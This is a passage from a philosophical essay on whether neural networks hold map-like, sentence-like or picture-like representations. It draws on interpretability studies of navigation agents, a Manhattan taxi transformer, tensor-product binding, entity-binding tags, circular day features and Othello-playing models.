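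According to Chu and colleagues, as reported by Dorrell and Whittington, the network splits the floor into two directions and tracks its position along each with a separate ring of units. Because each ring covers one direction, its units respond in stripes. Together the two rings make a torus, since every combination of a point on one ring and a point on the other is a possible state. The network then builds grid units from the stripes because its training targets favor that spacing. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid units may help translate the network's state into place-cell activity, because disabling them causes an error that stays almost constant along a path, whereas errors in path integration should accumulate.

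This is a problem for anyone who identifies a map by finding the most map-like pattern. Judged by their rate maps, the hexagonal units are the best candidates, but the network tracks its position with stripes. Someone who thinks structure fixes the format can reply that the torus is structure too, and that it explains how the network works. That is right, but the rate maps of single units didn't reveal which structure mattered. Grid units could also have formed the torus, as grid cells apparently do in rats. Measured connections in the brain suggest that grid cells themselves update the position estimate, with help from cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement. No trained network has reproduced this mechanism, according to Dorrell and Whittington, so Schøyen's result doesn't show that rats' grid cells play no part in tracking position.

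In other agents, a unit's response pattern does match its function. In *Navigation task and action space*, noise in units that resembled place cells harmed the agents most on a task that required them to locate themselves. On another task, noise in any single unit was catastrophic, so a unit's role depended on what the agent had to do. Many units are also hard to classify. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that 22.9% of one agent's units responded to the same region in different environments, 6.4% to landmarks wherever they were, and 65.8% to a mixture of location and landmarks. Facchin's complaint that place cells respond to much more than places applies to networks as well.

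### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Path integration requires only a record of the current position, while a map should also help a traveller choose a route. Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents that could sense only their own movement. The agents had to reach a point at a given distance and direction. They learned by trial and error, with rewards, and nothing in their design favoured mapping.

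The navigation agents trained by Wijmans and colleagues succeeded about 95% of the time in environments they had never encountered. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used memories of about 1,000 earlier steps. The researchers found maps in the agents' memories, along with units that detected collisions.

A shortcut across open ground would be weak evidence of a map, because an agent can find the straight line home by adding up its movements. Getting around obstacles also requires information about where they are. A blind agent has to learn this from its own movements and collisions and keep it in memory, so its shortcuts are better evidence that it uses a map than those of an agent with a camera, which might head for an opening it can see.

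Wijmans and colleagues describe the maps as selective and dependent on the task. Gaps in a map make it a worse match for the building on a purely structural view, but we should expect them on a use-based view, because an agent has no reason to keep what doesn't help it reach its goal.

### The taxi model and its map of Manhattan

A model can also make good moves while appearing to have an inaccurate map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of the origin, the destination and the turns in between, and the models learned to predict the next turn. The best model, trained on random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

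Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied, and it looked little like Manhattan. They also tested whether the models treated two routes to the same intersection as leading to the same place. If the models did, any continuation likely after one route should have been likely after the other, but often it wasn't. When the researchers forced the best model off course three quarters of the time, its performance dropped sharply. They concluded that the models had not recovered the true map.

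Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and disagreed. They averaged its activation vectors at each intersection to find a direction for that intersection, and these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used these directions, they chose cases where the taxi was one move from its goal, subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the goal but required a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8% of the time when they used the directions for random intersections.

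A separate signal encodes the direction from the taxi to its goal. When Beckmann and colleagues set it to north or south, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant goals.

They trace the model's bad routes to errors in how it represents the taxi's location. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their directions overlap. On long rides far from the goal, which were rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share that reached the goal despite forced detours from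 63.1% to 71.9%.

This is good evidence that a faithful map can produce incoherent routes, though many detours still failed after the correction. It also supports Anderson's point that behaviour alone can't separate a representation from the process that uses it. Vafa's method attributed every illegal turn to the map, but the fault was at least partly in how the model located itself on the map. Beckmann's result doesn't extend to all the taxi models, however. For one trained on shortest paths, the same method identified only 12.7% of intersections reliably, and the model failed every forced detour.

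The network's vectors for two intersections tend to be close together if a taxi can make the same turns at both, even when the intersections are far apart, and distance on the street matters less. Beckmann and colleagues think this arrangement limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections, because a turn that is legal at one is then often legal at the other. If distance between vectors fixed the format, the map would show what a driver can do next more than where things are.

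The model also contains something closer to an ordinary street plan. Weighted sums of the intersection directions give latitude and longitude almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), even for intersections the researchers left out when fitting the weights. But they have not shown that the model uses this layout. Their interventions show that it uses the legal turns at each intersection and the compass direction of the goal, and that it can update its position by following streets. When they added an intersection's direction and then fed in a turn, the correct next intersection was the most strongly activated for 76.6% of the streets tested. A diagram of links between stations, with no scale, could support all of this except the compass direction of the goal.

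The compass is the best reason to think that the layout matters, because it's hard to see how the model could work out the direction of a distant goal from links alone. Researchers could test this by shifting the taxi's vector along the direction that encodes latitude, leaving the intersection signal unchanged, and seeing whether the compass turns.

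## Can a vector have sentence-like structure?

Vectors are well suited to map-like representation because activation space has distances and directions. It has nothing that corresponds as obviously to a subject or a verb, so many philosophers have doubted that a network of simple units could have a discursive (sentence-like) format, in which separable constituents combine by rules.

### Six marks of a sentence-like format

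Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the mind uses a language of thought alongside other formats. They list six properties of such a language:

- Discrete constituents. Someone can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave "pink" untouched.
- Role-filler independence. "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" both have an agent, the one who loves, and a patient, the one who is loved. The roles stay the same whoever fills them, and "Ann" is the same word in either role.
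- Predicate-argument structure. "John smokes" applies a predicate to a name, and the result is true or false. This structure has to be in the vehicle, so a single unit that switches on when John smokes doesn't have it.
- Logical operators. There are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", which work the same way whatever they apply to.
- Inferential promiscuity. The representations feed automatic inferences that depend on logical form and don't need a natural language. An example is the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".
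- Abstract content. A symbol can represent a bottle without representing any particular shape or colour.

A format can have some of these properties and lack others, so it can be more or less language-like. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues doubt that all six are necessary, and they say compositionality alone is not enough, because maps arguably have it too. Most of the evidence about networks concerns constituents and roles. These matter most because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues generally take predicates and logical operators to require role-filler independence.

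In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks lack this kind of structure. As Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani summarise the argument, a mind that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which requires thoughts to have discrete parts that keep their identity and combine by rules. The argument bears on format because these parts have to be present in the vehicle and affect processing. A rule for getting from "Ann sings and Bo dances" to "Ann sings" works because the first sentence contains the second. A network might have one unit for "Ann loves Bo" and another for "Bo loves Ann". We could label the units with those sentences, but the words in our labels would not affect the network's processing.

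### Binding names to roles

Suppose a network represents Ann by (1, 2) and Bo by (3, 1). If it represents a sentence by adding the vectors of the people in it, both "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" become (4, 3). To tell these sentences apart, the network also has to record who does what to whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Each role gets a vector too, say (1, 1) for the agent and (1, −1) for the patient. To bind a name to a role, the network takes the tensor product of their vectors, multiplying every number in the name's vector by every number in the role's. Ann as agent is (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1), or (1, 1, 2, 2). The network then adds the bound vectors.

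| | Ann loves Bo | Bo loves Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ann: (1, 1, 2, 2) | Bo: (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Patient | Bo: (3, −3, 1, −1) | Ann: (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The two sentences now have different vectors, and we can recover the names from each. We find the agent by averaging the first two entries and then the last two. For (4, −2, 3, 1), this gives (1, 2), which is Ann. We find the patient by subtracting the second entry from the first and the fourth from the third, then halving each result. This gives (3, 1), which is Bo. The same steps applied to (4, 2, 3, −1) give Bo as agent and Ann as patient. Every step is a weighted sum, so one layer of a network could do it, and the same weights would work for a name that had never appeared in that role.

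This recovery, called unbinding, is exact when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a sum of scaled copies of the others. Suppose we add a third role, the recipient of a gift, and give it the vector (2, 0), which is the sum of the other two. Ann as recipient is then (2, 0, 4, 0), the same vector as Ann loving herself. Role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles, so a sentence with a verb role as well would need longer role vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues note in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not quite independent.

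### Are recoverable constituents really there?

Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality in 1990. In concatenative compositionality, a complex representation contains its constituents, as the written sentence "Ann loves Bo" contains "Ann". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable processes that build the complex representation from its constituents and take it apart again. The number 24, which a program can use to store the pair (3, 1), is compositional only in the functional sense. The same is true of the vector (4, −2, 3, 1), since neither Ann's numbers nor Bo's appear in it.

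But this depends on which role vectors we chose. With (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient, the vector for "Ann loves Bo" is (1, 3, 2, 1). Ann's numbers are the first and third entries and Bo's are the second and fourth, so the vector does contain its constituents. As with the nine-patch image and its rotated version, later layers that read only weighted sums could use either code.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate compositionality. In their view, the original elements lose their identity when they combine, which sacrifices role-filler independence. In the example, Ann contributes (1, 1, 2, 2) as agent and (1, −1, 2, −2) as patient, and these vectors are at right angles, so they are no more alike than two unrelated vectors. But Ann's two contributions are also at right angles in the second code, where her numbers are literal parts of the vector.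 The written name "Ann" also appears in different places on the page in the two sentences, and it counts as the same word because it has the same shape in both. Similarly, the numbers 1 and 2 multiply the role vector whether Ann is agent or patient.

A structure-based account must again specify what counts as a part, as it did with the image. Only the second code has constituents if the parts are single entries, but both codes have them if the parts can be subspaces. In the first code, the agent's contribution always has the form (p, p, q, q) and the patient's has the form (p, −p, q, −q), and any four numbers divide into two such contributions in exactly one way. But four pixel values from a photograph also divide this way, and they have no agent, so a structure-based account requires a further reason to divide the vector like this.

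On a use-based account, the vector's format is sentence-like because of how later layers process it. If a later layer changes the sign of only the second and fourth entries, (4, −2, 3, 1) becomes (4, 2, 3, −1), and so "Ann loves Bo" becomes "Bo loves Ann". The same operation works for any two names. It responds to the roles without recovering either name, which meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand that structure affect processing, although the vehicle doesn't contain the names as separate pieces. If later layers read only the first and third entries, they get 4 and 3 for both sentences, so their output can't depend on who loves whom. On this account, the same vector would then not have a sentence-like format for those layers.

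The use-based answer needs a limit on which processes count, just as alignment maps needed limits. Van Gelder requires the processes to be general, which rules out a table that recovers the names from a list of known vectors, because the table would have no entry for a new combination. Researchers can therefore test a trained network for generality by checking whether it handles a familiar name in an unfamiliar role.

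### Tags that link words

A transformer has a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, so it needs a way to record which words belong together. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds one tag, itself a vector, to the vectors for "Alice" and "France", and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". It would then answer a question about Bob by finding the country with the matching tag.

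To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. The accuracy of LLaMA 30B fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, as expected if the model now represented Alice as living in Bangkok. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both pairs restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

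The tags seem to be largely independent of what they mark. In a task that paired three people with three countries, the model was right 88% of the time when Feng and Steinhardt replaced its tags with ones estimated from the same task, and 71% of the time with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Chance was about 33%. This is good evidence for something like role-filler independence, though the tags mark which pair a word belongs to rather than its grammatical role. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

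The tags are also less like symbols in that the distance between them matters. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confused two pairs when their tags were close together in activation space, but not when the tags were further apart. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related arrangement for texts that give each entity several attributes. A low-dimensional subspace contains a cell for each combination of entity and relation. Patching activations within the subspace changes which attribute the model predicts, and the prediction switches at the boundaries between cells. So the position of a vector varies continuously while the answer changes in steps, as when later layers treat whole regions of activation space as symbols.

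### Following a chain of variables

In a computer program, a variable is a name that stands for a value. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer from scratch on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, mixed with irrelevant ones. To give the value of w, the model has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2.

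Training had three phases. At first the model learned only that the answer is a number, and got about 12% right. Then it learned to guess the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because the programs tended to put the start of a long chain near the top. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To find out how, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched vectors from the changed program into the original one. The new number's effect moved along the chain from one layer to the next. One attention head handled both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents different steps similarly. They also found 10 directions in activation space that encoded numbers and 26 that encoded variable names. Swapping only the number directions between programs produced the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only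 the name directions did so 87% of the time. One vector therefore held a name and a value that could be changed separately, like words in a sentence.

The model still used its earlier shortcut, though. When the answer was on the first line, it usually copied the number from there in an early layer, and it followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail. Measuring accuracy couldn't have revealed this, since the model got nearly every program right. A sentence-like mechanism may therefore explain only some of a model's correct answers.

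### Replacing a network's code with a formula

McCoy and colleagues tested Smolensky's proposal more directly. They began with small networks that reverse a list of letters. One half of each network compresses the list into a single vector, and the other half writes the letters out backwards. The researchers combined the letters and their positions in tensor products, applied a linear transformation, and trained this formula to match the network's vectors. Then they gave the formula's vectors to the second half to see whether it still reversed the lists.

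McCoy and colleagues report that such replacements left behaviour largely unchanged, both in small networks and in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The match alone doesn't establish role-filler independence. If each filler and each role had its own dimension, the linear transformation could give every pair its own vector, such as one for "scientist as subject" that was unrelated to the one for "scientist as object". The formula would then be a lookup table. To test for this, they fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

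They also edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject-adjective role to the object-adjective role. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is the best evidence so far that something like Smolensky's roles affects what a language model does.

The roles need not be available everywhere in a model's activations. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a small part of activation space in three language models, in which each direction tends to make the model say a particular word. They varied the word order of their sentences so that a person's position didn't reveal whether that person was the agent or the patient. A linear probe could identify the role almost perfectly from the full vector, but it did worse on the small part alone than on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the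 most active of these word directions selectively damaged binding in only one of the three models. A process that read only this part could recover who was in the sentence but not what role each person played, like the layer that read only the first and third entries of Smolensky's vector.

### When the binding gets fuzzy

Feng and Steinhardt worked mainly with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of items and found that binding became less orderly. They distinguished three ways in which a model might look up an answer. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers patched the vector at the end of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.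 The result depends on what that vector carries:

- If it carries the position of the right pair, which is second, the model should answer "jam".
- If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale".
- If it carries a pointer to the answer, "pie", the model should answer "pie".

With 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the name and the pointer. When it used position and missed, it usually picked a group near the right one, and more distant errors were rarer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models, and a formula combining the three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

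This result gives some support to the view that language models only approximate sentence-like structure. A program that stores 20 pairs in memory can retrieve the tenth as easily as the first. If a model used a discrete pointer that sometimes failed at random, it should pick each of the wrong pairs about equally often. Mistakes that cluster around the right position look more like the distance effect in number comparison, and suggest an analog scale of position. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think such networks may approximate compositionality by non-symbolic means. On this view, which they trace to Smolensky, a language of thought is a useful idealisation and not a description of how the network works.

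A defender of the language of thought could reply that people also remember the beginning and end of a list best, and that memory limits don't show that thoughts lack constituents. Linguists similarly separate what speakers know about grammar from the mistakes they make when tired. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani think this reply comes close to begging the question, because it protects the hypothesis from errors that could count against it.

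The errors in long lists count more against some parts of the hypothesis than others, however. The signals that carried a name or a pointer favoured one group without spreading to its neighbours, and only the position signal was fuzzy. So in these models the people and foods behave much like discrete constituents, while position, which is one of the ways of finding them, behaves like a place on a scale.

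## Do language models hold several formats in one activation space?

A language model tracking a long list of pairs seems to mix formats, since the same activation vectors carry both discrete names and a graded signal for position. The degree of mixing depends on what else the vectors carry and which parts of the model read them.

### The medium and its readers

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. These vectors, as they pass from layer to layer, form the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so a vector in a late layer is a sum of contributions from many earlier layers. Klein locates a model's representation of the current text in the residual stream, because the weights don't change with the text.

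Three kinds of component read the stream. Attention heads compare tokens with each other, a small network in each layer processes each token's vector separately, and a final step takes weighted sums of the last vector to score possible next tokens.

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by one grid of weights to get a query and by another to get a key. It then scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If the query is (2, 1) and two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 3 and 1. The head turns the scores into proportions and copies more information from the first token than from the second.

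### Mallory's several formats

Mallory thinks it should be uncontroversial that language models have more than one format, since natural language already combines words that refer, sentences that are true or false, and devices that mark an utterance as a question or a command. He finds at least three kinds of representation in transformers.

Before the network processes text, a program gives each token an arbitrary number. If "cat" is 512 and "dog" is 87, the difference between the numbers represents nothing. Mallory calls these representations nominal. They are weak evidence that activation space holds several formats, because the network immediately replaces each number with a learned vector, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors.

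Other contents correspond to directions in activation space, which may involve many units and can be analog. Mallory's third kind consists of relations between vectors. These meet his condition for structural representation because attention heads take dot products, which make the relations available to the rest of the model. He contrasts this with a recurrent network, which compresses all its input into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of two words. A recurrent network might still learn to approximate such a comparison, so the contrast is safest when limited to the operations built into the design.

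Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied what these dot products depend on. They trained a single attention head to pick one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables, and located the subspace that carried each variable. When they exchanged two items' coordinates in both subspaces, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Exchanging coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect. They also used the method to find subspaces for categories of things and for the tags that bind words together in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

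This is good evidence that heads use relations between vectors, but the relation may be no more than an exact match. A head that only finds exact matches would work equally well with arbitrary codes, as long as each item had a different one. To show that attention uses something map-like, researchers need a case in which the order of the vectors or the distance between them matters.

### Days on a circle

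Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for representations that need more than one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they count as two separate features. A circle is a single feature because a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for its vertical one.

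They used sparse autoencoders to find such features. These are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. They then grouped similar directions and examined each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

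They then gave three models questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Days (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months, so GPT-2 had the circles but could not use them for this task.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the vector for the starting day or month. They moved the vector to the point on the circle for a different day or month and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. They also moved Mistral's vector to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

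The result shows that the models use the circle, but not whether they rotate the vector or look up the nearest day in a table, the two processes that could update the animal's heading. The circle may also have a finer scale than whole days, since in a late layer of Mistral the vector for "very late on Monday" lay further towards Tuesday than the vector for "very early on Monday". But Engels and colleagues only plotted these vectors and did not test whether the model uses the positions between days.

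Both models also failed at plain sums such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), which have the same structure as the questions about days. Unfamiliar notation may explain the failure. If it doesn't, the models have an operation specific to days rather than a general one for cycles of seven, and Klein's content-neutral formats are a poor fit for them.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic first published in October 2025, gives a better example of attention using order. In a text whose lines all have the same maximum width, the model has to predict where each line ends. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it has to keep a running total of the tokens' lengths and compare it with the line width.

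Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the running total as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions of activation space. Attention heads "twist" this curve to estimate how much room is left. The researchers report that interventions on the model confirmed this account and that some strings of characters disrupt the count.

A simplified example shows what the twist does. Suppose the count and the line width both lie on a circle, with 3 degrees for each character. A count of 55 is at 165 degrees and a width of 60 is at 180 degrees. If a head compared the two directly, its score would peak when the line was full, which is too late. If its weights first rotate the count forward by 15 degrees, the score peaks when five characters remain. The same rotation works for a width of 80, because a count of 75 is also 15 degrees short. If the counts lay in a scrambled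 order, no single rotation would work for every width.

This case meets Mallory's conditions for structural representation, since a relation between two vectors stands for a relation between two lengths and the attention heads calculate with that relation. The curve is also organised in Shea's sense, because one mechanism covers every width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* uses linear probes and plots to look for the same representation in models with public weights, but neither method tests whether attention relies on the curve.

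### Places and objects

Maps of real places were an early example of this kind of structure. In work from 2023 that Williams describes, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia. Along certain directions, the activations for an event fell between those for earlier and later events. Williams counts this structure as representation only if the model uses it. A probe can plot Paris and Rome from two separate texts, but the model may never compare them.

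In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the six spatial relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) almost perfectly. When the researchers reduced the relation vectors to three dimensions, the vectors for opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the vectors for "above" and "right" gave a direction about 7 degrees from the vector for "diagonally above and to the right".

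In the full activation space, the fit was much looser. The same sum was about 67 degrees from its target, while unrelated directions are usually about 90 degrees apart. "In front" and "behind" were barely opposites. The three-dimensional layout is therefore only a small part of what the vectors contain, and the case for it depends on whether the model uses that part.

To test this, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the spatial directions to the final token's vector and asked the model where the object was. For "above", "below" and "left", the model's answer matched the added direction in all 100 cases. It matched in 79 cases for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it takes several tokens, but this cannot explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

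Even successful interventions are weak evidence that the model uses a layout. Adding the direction for "above" just before the model answers might only make it more likely to say "above". A more convincing test would change the cup's position in the model's activations and then ask about a book that the text places to the left of the cup. If the model works from a layout, its answer about the book should change too.

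### A board in one vector

In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board. Using a probe, they could decode the contents of each square from the network's activations. When they changed a square in the activations, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

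Their probes had to be nonlinear. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes also work if each square is labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". If the network represents "mine" as 1 and "theirs" as −1, and Black's turn as 1 and White's turn as −1, then a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is 1, and a weighted sum cannot calculate a product. The network did represent the colours, but in a form that a linear probe could not read directly. According to Tehenan and colleagues, transformers trained on chess also develop linear representations of the board.

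The accounts of format would classify these cases roughly as follows.

| Case | Maley | Mallory | Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Analog, because order round the circle mirrors the order of the days | Analog, and structural if something compares two days | One value that can move round a ring |
| Character counts | Analog | Structural, because heads compare the count with the width | One value |
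| Places and dates | Analog, if the model represents them | Undecided until researchers find an operation that uses them | One or two values |
| Object positions | Analog, if the model represents them | Analog at most | Three values |
| Othello boards | Separate contents for each square, not a magnitude | Nominal values in 64 places | An array, if processing treats it as one |

The last row is the most interesting, because Klein counts an array among the richer formats that he thinks transformers probably lack. The experiments show that the network uses the contents of individual squares, but not that it treats the squares as an array, where each square has neighbours in fixed directions. The network might have learned separately, for each of the 64 squares, which other squares are relevant to it. In that case, to use Mallory's distinction, the weights would store the layout and the activation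 vector would carry 64 labelled values.

### Klein's case for simple formats

Klein's argument is about the whole sequence of vectors. He calls sets sublinear, lists linear, and trees, graphs and arrays supralinear. Linguists have argued since Chomsky's work in the 1950s that human grammar needs more than a linear order. If transformers can support only a linear format, they do not process language as people do, even if they use it well.

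Klein begins with transformers in which every token can attend to every other. If their input contained no information about position, shuffling the tokens would only shuffle the results in the same way. "Cats eat fish and" and "fish eat cats and" would lead to the same next word. He compares the residual stream to a bag of Scrabble tiles, because the basic operations give no tile a special place. Engineers therefore add information about position to each token's vector, but the operations themselves still don't depend on order.

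Most language models that generate text also have a mask, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones. The first four vectors for "When lions eat humans they get a bad" are therefore essentially the same as the vectors for "When lions eat humans" alone. This gives the stream a definite order, so its format is at least linear. Klein thinks the mask also prevents any richer format. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". Only the later words settle which it is, and the mask stops them from changing the vector for "fish". He argues that building a grammatical tree requires later words to attach to earlier structure in this way.

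Klein accepts that a transformer can represent facts about grammar, much as a photograph can show a graph without being one. As Sprevak and Fallon describe his view, the models can represent complex structures, but their internal formats are remarkably simple. Klein proposes that a transformer learns to imitate simple machines that move from state to state as they read a text.

In a note on the draft dated August 2025, he says that he is not entirely happy with it but stands by the general argument. He admits in the paper that the argument is "not an entirely knockdown" one, because each later vector could carry the whole structure up to that point. But he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, and thinks it would demand too much of each vector. His examples come from an early OpenAI model, and he expects the simplest models to work much like more sophisticated ones.

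### Building a tree without changing its parts

The best reply uses Klein's own example of a pair. Joining two objects in a pair leaves both unchanged. For the sentence "old men sing", a program can join "old" with "men", then join that pair with "sing". This produces a tree without altering anything built in an earlier step.

A transformer could do something similar. The vector for "need" could record a link back to "fish" and the label "verb", while the vector for "fish" stayed uncommitted. Each vector would need to contain only its own links, because attention could follow them to the rest of the tree. Klein already allows position information to turn an unordered collection into a list, so it would be odd to rule out learned links that turn a list into a tree. The number of layers would limit how many links the model could follow before answering, but people also lose track of deeply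 nested sentences.

This reply shows that the design permits richer formats, but not that trained models have them. The tags that link names to countries and the transformer that traced one variable to another are evidence of pairs and chains. These structures fit Klein's definition well, since the models can recover one member of a pair from the other and their answers change when researchers swap the tags.

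Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey evidence that models' handling of grammar depends on more than word order. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer noun, "cabinet". Models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs are adjacent can still make them agree when many words come between them. Erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations makes it worse at verb agreement. Researchers have also identified the parts of models that handle agreement and some longer-range dependencies.

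Klein could answer that a model may use the fact that "keys" is plural without having a tree, which is a fair reply for agreement. Dependencies that cross several clauses are harder to explain this way. Even so, establishing a tree format would require intervening on the links themselves, for example by moving a phrase from one branch to another in the activations and checking whether the model's later predictions all change accordingly.

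Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a model can do nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. Klein tries to avoid this mistake by arguing from what the design makes mathematically impossible. But his proof covers only the mask and the treatment of order. His further conclusion that the model's format is limited rests on a judgement about what training is likely to produce, and the best way to check that is to study trained models.

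Klein's argument is also compatible with much of what Mallory says. For Klein, a day on a circle or a count on a curve is one value inside one tile of the bag. Mallory can find analog and structural formats within and between the vectors even if the sequence of vectors is only a list. They disagree about cases that need many parts in a fixed arrangement, such as sentences and boards.

### Is any of this a picture?

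The circle for days fails the picture principle, because the two coordinates of Monday's point do not represent two parts of Monday. The curve for character counts fails for the same reason the thermometer does.

The landmark probes assign each place a single point, which is not a picture. A text that names several cities would produce a point for each, and together these might form something like a map. This would require attention heads that compare the cities' positions, as heads in Claude compare a character count with a line width.

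The representation of the Othello board comes closest to a picture. If the directions for the 64 squares count as its parts, it passes the grain version of the test, as the nine-patch image did. The interventions justify this choice of parts, because changing how the network represents one square changes what it predicts. But a written list with one entry per square would also pass, since any selection of entries describes part of the board. So passing the test does not clearly make the representation a picture.

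A list lacks a way to use the board's spatial arrangement. In Othello, the rule for trapping a line of discs is the same everywhere on the board. If the network detects trapped lines in every corner with the same operation, and that operation moves from square to square, it treats the vector more like a picture, whereas if it has a separate rule for each corner, the vector is closer to a list. Researchers can look in the weights for either kind of processing.

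### One vector, two attention heads

Different features of one vector can have different formats, as when a vector encodes both a word's meaning and the binding tag that marks the word. The harder case, which came up with the heading circle, is when two processes read the same feature in different ways.

Attention makes it easy to use the same activations in different ways. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and two heads compare each day with Monday. Both compute the same dot products, but the second head's weights multiply them by 10 before the head turns them into proportions.

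| Day | Share of attention, first head | Share of attention, second head |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 31% | 96% |
| Tuesday or Sunday | 21% each | 2% each |
| Wednesday or Saturday | 9% each | under 0.1% each |
| Thursday or Friday | 5% each | under 0.1% each |

The first head blends information from the days in proportion to how close they are, which makes sense only because neighbouring days are adjacent on the circle. The second head picks out Monday almost as if each day had its own symbol, and would work nearly as well if the other six days changed places. As with the heading circle, a use-based account gives the vector for Tuesday a different format for each head, while a structure-based account gives it one circular format, which the second head barely uses.

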